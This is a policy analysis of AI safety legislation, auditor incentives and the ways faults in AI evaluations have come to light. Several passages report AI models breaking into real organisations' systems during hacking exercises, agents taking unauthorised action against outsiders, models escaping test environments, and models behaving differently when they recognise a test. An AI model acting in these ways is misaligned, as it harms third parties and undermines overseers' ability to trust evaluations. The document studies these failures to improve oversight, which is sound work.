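The main danger of letting developers choose their verifier is that verifiers may compete by being lenient. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. If the regulator picks the verifier at random, the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer picks and can find out in advance what each verifier would conclude, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent.

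Developers would have leverage over verifiers even if they could not predict verdicts well. Very few companies would meet the threshold for a very large developer, so each would be a valuable client. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them.

Payment rules only partly remove evaluators' incentive to please developers. The July text bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. But an evaluator paid a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar incentive before the trial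 there changed how they were chosen and paid.

Under FRONTIER, the regulator must also revoke a verifier's licence if a model turns out not to have had adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a suitable remedy, and the developer had failed to act on it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the regulator first has to discover that the model was unsafe. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which would work better for common harms than for catastrophes. A lenient verifier might keep its licence for years because no disaster had happened yet, much as Fannie Mae kept passing its stress test while house prices were rising.

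Revoking a licence is also a drastic way to correct a verifier's method. If only three verifiers exist and two companies depend on one of them, the regulator may hesitate to shut it down over outdated questions. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Having a second verifier repeat the evaluation would help more. If the developer in the example has found a verifier that will pass its dangerous model, and the regulator picks one of the other four at random to repeat the work, the second verifier would fail the model about 88 per cent of the time. This disagreement, which a single official test could never produce, would not prove which verifier was right, but it would show the regulator where to investigate.

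A second opinion would add nothing if all five verifiers used the same popular benchmark, because they would pass the same dangerous models. A regulator could reduce this risk by refusing to license a fifth verifier whose plan closely copied the other four, though the July text does not require this.

### Whether compulsory audits are premature

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, calls state audit rules premature because standards for auditing AI are still developing. If a state requires audits now, auditors may adopt weak methods, and companies may later have to redo the work under a federal standard. The association has a financial interest in the issue because some of its members could have to pay for such audits, but the EU's postponement shows that missing standards can be an obstacle.

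In September 2026, twenty organisations took the opposite view in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and several AI safety groups. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and argued that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". They cited a series of AI incidents that summer and said that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

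The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of audit. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the results and told its board about them, without an agreed method for measuring catastrophic risk. The Business Software Alliance's objection is stronger against requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe, because nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for every serious danger.

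But a company can pass a compliance audit by writing a framework that demands little and following it. If customers then take "independently audited" to mean "safe", the audit gives them false assurance even though the auditor made no mistake. Lawmakers could reduce the confusion by requiring the published report to state prominently that the auditor did not assess whether the framework was adequate.

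The same disagreement appears in two academic papers from 2025. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that AI policy should be informed by scientific evidence and should speed up its production. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices and protect outside researchers who look for faults. SB 53 largely follows this approach.

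*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, warns against setting too high a standard of evidence. It adds that companies control much of the information about their models, so a government that demands strong proof of danger gives them a reason not to look for it. Casper and colleagues want early rules to make developers document and investigate risks, including through assessments by independent third parties.

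Both papers support rules that produce evidence, so they differ less in practice than their titles suggest. They disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether a danger is real. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise improving the connection between evidence and policy, while Casper and colleagues put more weight on the harm that could come from waiting for proof.

Casper's argument counters much of the Business Software Alliance's objection. Immature standards are a reason to start auditing if the audits show which methods fail. That reasoning gives less support to letting an auditor's verdict decide whether a company can sell its model. A state could require audits immediately, publish the methods and main findings, and penalize bad results only once different auditors reach similar conclusions. Staging the penalties this way would leave the public exposed if an early audit found a serious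 danger and nobody had the power to act on it.

### An 18-month wait with emergency powers

The SAFE draft deals with that problem by introducing emergency powers first. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A test the government designs in 2027 might not cover what models can do by 2029. But the government needs time to hire evaluators, write standards and secure the models it will examine. In the EU, the tests were not ready by the original deadline, and an earlier deadline would not have made them ready sooner.

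What officials do during the delay matters more than its length. If they spend 18 months writing standards and first try them on a real model in January 2029, every developer will face untested standards at once, and the bill would be a simultaneous rollout with long notice. Officials could instead try each draft test on existing models, including some with deliberately planted faults, and publish which tests missed the faults.

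The Commerce Secretary would also need evidence to use the emergency powers, but during the first 18 months might have to decide whether a model was dangerous without results from the new government evaluators. The Secretary could use the developer's own tests, whistleblower reports or audits required by Illinois. The SAFE outline would leave such state rules in place, because its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

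FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. If federal verifiers had proved too lenient, Illinois could not have added a stricter audit. The revised bill drops this restriction, so developers may have to satisfy several overlapping sets of rules. That costs them more, but one state's auditor may catch what a federal verifier misses.

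## How faults in AI evaluations have come to light

A second auditor helps only if its methods can reveal the fault. Faults in AI evaluations have been discovered in several ways. Experts found some by reading research papers, and a security alarm exposed another. One lasted for months, until a rival company's announcement prompted somebody to look. No law made the sale of a model depend on any of these tests, so the cases reveal little about faults that appear only when there are penalties. They also leave out faults that nobody noticed or published.

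### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Close reading alone can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then judged each benchmark's construct validity, which is whether its score was good evidence of the ability it was supposed to measure.

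Almost every paper had a weakness. Among those that defined the ability they were testing, nearly half used a definition that experts dispute, such as one for "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Some benchmarks borrow questions from exams that ban calculators and therefore use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on these questions doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

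The review shows how often researchers failed to support their claims, but not how often a benchmark gives the wrong answer, because the experts did not test any models themselves. Experts reviewing the same paper also disagreed fairly often, with agreement between pairs averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A regulator would therefore be unwise to let one reviewer decide whether a test is valid, but it could have the test reviewed before any company takes it. For instance, a careful reviewer could have seen in advance that New York City's impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees.

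Other tests measure a real ability, but not quite the one users need. Most benchmarks record whether a model can answer a question, while a patient with chest pain needs a chatbot that answers correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

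The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86 per cent of the groups on average. Even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 85 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency, so an agency that looked only at single tries might treat two very different products as near equals.

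A small pilot would easily find this problem, because all 18 models were less consistent than their single-try scores suggested. A regulator could have seen the gap by testing any one of them repeatedly. Testing several variants also matters, because when one of the stronger models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one. A medical test with a single wording for each emergency could therefore miss many errors.

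Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an error. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted those refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting them as correct would have raised its consistency score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. In the chatbot test, a refusal to discuss chest pain might be a sensible precaution or a failure to catch a heart attack, and the agency would have to decide how to score it before anyone's licence depended on the result.

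The questions in an evaluation can also be faulty. Kelly and colleagues rechecked 251 groups of questions that people could answer and threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Their method may have produced an unusually large share of bad questions, because they kept only questions that some model had failed, and a model will seem to fail any question with a wrong answer key. Still, a health agency that writes 1,000 patient messages should expect to find some bad ones, and doctors could find them without involving any company.

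### Faults in the set-up

A sound test can give a wrong result if the people running it set up the computers badly. In the most serious known cases, such mistakes also affected organisations that were not involved in the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a series of hacking exercises. In each one, a Claude model had to break into another machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Across six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

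Neither company knew about the open connection. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs. Within two days, Anthropic found the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had reported its incident only to a regulator, in confidence, Anthropic might have kept running the faulty exercises.

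In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The tests had therefore been producing evidence of the fault for months without anyone noticing. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, by the detection formula, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one, and a regulator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. These figures are rough, because four of the six break-ins happened in the same exercise and so were not independent. But a technician could have checked for the fault on the first day, without waiting for a break-in, by trying to load a web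 page from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledged that checking internet access beforehand would have helped.

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a much more common problem. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

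If about one run in twelve goes wrong, a pilot of 35 independent runs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. But the choice of models would matter more than the number of runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of the 10 bad ones. The other six models had one bad run in their 79, and at that rate a 35-run pilot without Mythos 5 would have had about a 36 per cent chance of including a bad run.

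AISI discovered the incident through its general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a research system on 28 July. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. The scores alone would probably not have revealed it, because an agent can complete a challenge by permitted or forbidden means. A regulator that receives only scores from its pilot could miss the same fault.

These cases show that a test can do damage while it is running, which is a reason to start small that the earlier five-year example leaves out. If a law had required every developer to run such exercises by the same date, more models could have attacked outsiders before anyone noticed. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. A company under a legal duty to test might hesitate to do that, so the law should let the regulator suspend a test immediately.

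Other set-up mistakes produce no warning. El Filali and Bedar describe tasks whose instructions omit a file location that the scoring depends on. A capable model can then fail because nobody told it where to put its answer. In a test for dangerous abilities, that failure makes the model look as if it lacks the ability. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by having a human expert attempt each task first. AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

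A mistake can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, but a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. A developer facing a penalty for such a result would search hard for the error, but it would have no reason to search for one that made its model seem harmless.

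### Secret questions and expensive settings

Developers can also raise their scores even when the tester has set up the evaluation correctly. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, developers gamed the benchmarks when those benchmarks rewarded a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed.

Keeping the benchmarks' content secret narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. A test that rewards the wrong abilities is still flawed, even though secrecy can stop a company from training on the answers.

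A simpler way to raise a real model's score is to have it reason more before it answers, which many models let the user control. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 63.1 per cent on a low reasoning setting and 80.5 per cent on a high one. A company could take a required test on the high setting and sell its chatbot on the low one, which is cheaper to run. Kelly and colleagues did not study whether any company does this. A pilot could reveal the loophole if the agency tried both settings, but only a rule with penalties would show how many companies use it.

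### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide if the model behaves differently in real use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. These signs do not show what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it studied its break-ins. It built a simulated version of one of the exercises and measured the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. The share was 82 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated, so the simulation may have made them look more dangerous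 than they would be in the real world. A model that behaved better because it recognised a test would instead look safer than it is.

Evaluators cannot tell whether the evaluation or the model was at fault just by reading what the model wrote about its situation. In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, partly because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on those statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour had hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

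A pilot report written in July could therefore have blamed the internet connection and recommended better cables and checks, without recommending any change to how developers test their models' behaviour. Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

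Requiring every company to run the same standard test would add little if a model recognises it every time. Evaluators could learn more from a small experiment that runs one scenario many times and changes only the clues that it is a test, much as Anthropic did, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A regulator could also compare test results with real use, as the EU did for diesel cars. Suppose a medical chatbot handles 96 per cent of emergencies correctly in the official test but only 90 per cent with real patients. Doctors who reviewed 200 real emergencies would find about 20 mistakes, instead of the eight expected from the test. This comparison needs many users but only one company, so it could begin in the first stage of a rollout. It works badly for catastrophic risks, such as attempts to build a biological weapon, because an agency cannot collect enough real cases.

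### Tests that go out of date

A test that works well in a pilot can be nearly useless by the time the law requires it. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also became much less useful within months, at least when models had a single try at each. Kelly and colleagues chose them between May and July 2026 because at least one model in a panel of five, later seven, had got them wrong. By November, the best model answered 98 per cent correctly. The panel included a small, cheap model, so some questions were probably easy for the best models from the start.

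The UK's hacking tests show how such a change could mislead a pilot. AISI reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks with stronger security. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest one, so a pilot that used only that model would have suggested that models were still far from solving it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it every time they completed a run. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

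#### What can change in 18 months

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a model as able to complete a task if the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

AISI makes similar estimates for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agency that had used the November figure to decide how long a test would stay useful would have had to revise its plan three months later.

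Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect after an 18-month delay. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in that time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.25 | About 5-fold |
| 4.7 months | 3.8 | About 14-fold |
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold |

Suppose an agency pilots a test of hacking ability in January 2027. The hardest task would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the best model can complete 25-hour tasks half the time. The test clearly separates stronger models from weaker ones, so the agency makes it compulsory from July 2028. At METR's rate, the best model can complete 100-hour tasks half the time after two doublings, in August 2027, so the pilot's result is out of date almost eleven months before the rule takes effect. By July 2028, the best model can complete 800-hour tasks half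 the time, and those are eight times as long as the hardest task in the test.

The real pace could be slower. Progress in software may not carry over to medical advice, and a model that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But even the oldest and slowest of the three estimates implies more than two doublings during the delay.

The way an outdated test fails depends on its purpose. If it is meant to detect dangerous hacking skills, every new model will eventually exceed its threshold, and the agency can no longer tell which ones need the strictest safeguards. If it is meant to show that a product is good enough to sell, every model will eventually pass, including those with new faults that the test does not cover.

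The agency could rerun the test on the newest models shortly before each stage takes effect, and change it if necessary. It would have to do this quickly, because at METR's rate task length would roughly triple in the six months or so that OFHEO took to amend its stress test. If the law fixes the test in advance, a longer phase-in gives companies more time to prepare but makes the test more likely to be outdated by the time it applies.

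#### Whether audits of procedures last longer

A supporter of staging can reply that this problem mainly affects tests of what a model can do. An auditor who checks whether a developer keeps its test machines off the internet, or whether it ran all the tests it promised, can ask much the same questions in 2028 as in 2026, so a pilot would still be a reasonable guide to such an audit after 18 months.

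This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of requirement differently, but procedures go out of date too. AISI had given agents open internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Such access was common in AI evaluations, so an audit based on common practice in early July 2026 would probably have approved it.

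### Which rollout would expose each fault

The second column of the table gives what people actually observed. The third is inference, except where it says otherwise.

| Fault | How it came to light | What would probably expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Experts read papers on 445 benchmarks | A review before any rollout (observed) |
| Inconsistent answers | Researchers asked 18 models the same questions repeatedly | A small pilot with repeated questions, since every model had the problem |
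| Common set-up fault | A security alarm during a series of 122 runs | A small pilot with varied models and live monitoring |
| Set-up fault that rarely causes visible harm | A search of old records after another company's disclosure | A technical check before testing. Running the test 141,006 times was not enough (observed) |
| Gaming | A simulation of AI developers, and outside measurements of diesel cars | Either rollout, if it has penalties, lasts long enough and allows outside checks |
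| Evaluation awareness | Signs in models' behaviour, and experiments that changed the clues | Neither rollout by itself. Evaluators would have to vary the clues or compare tests with real use |
| Going out of date | Newer models' scores on the same test | Neither rollout if testing stops after the pilot. Either one if the agency keeps retesting with new models |
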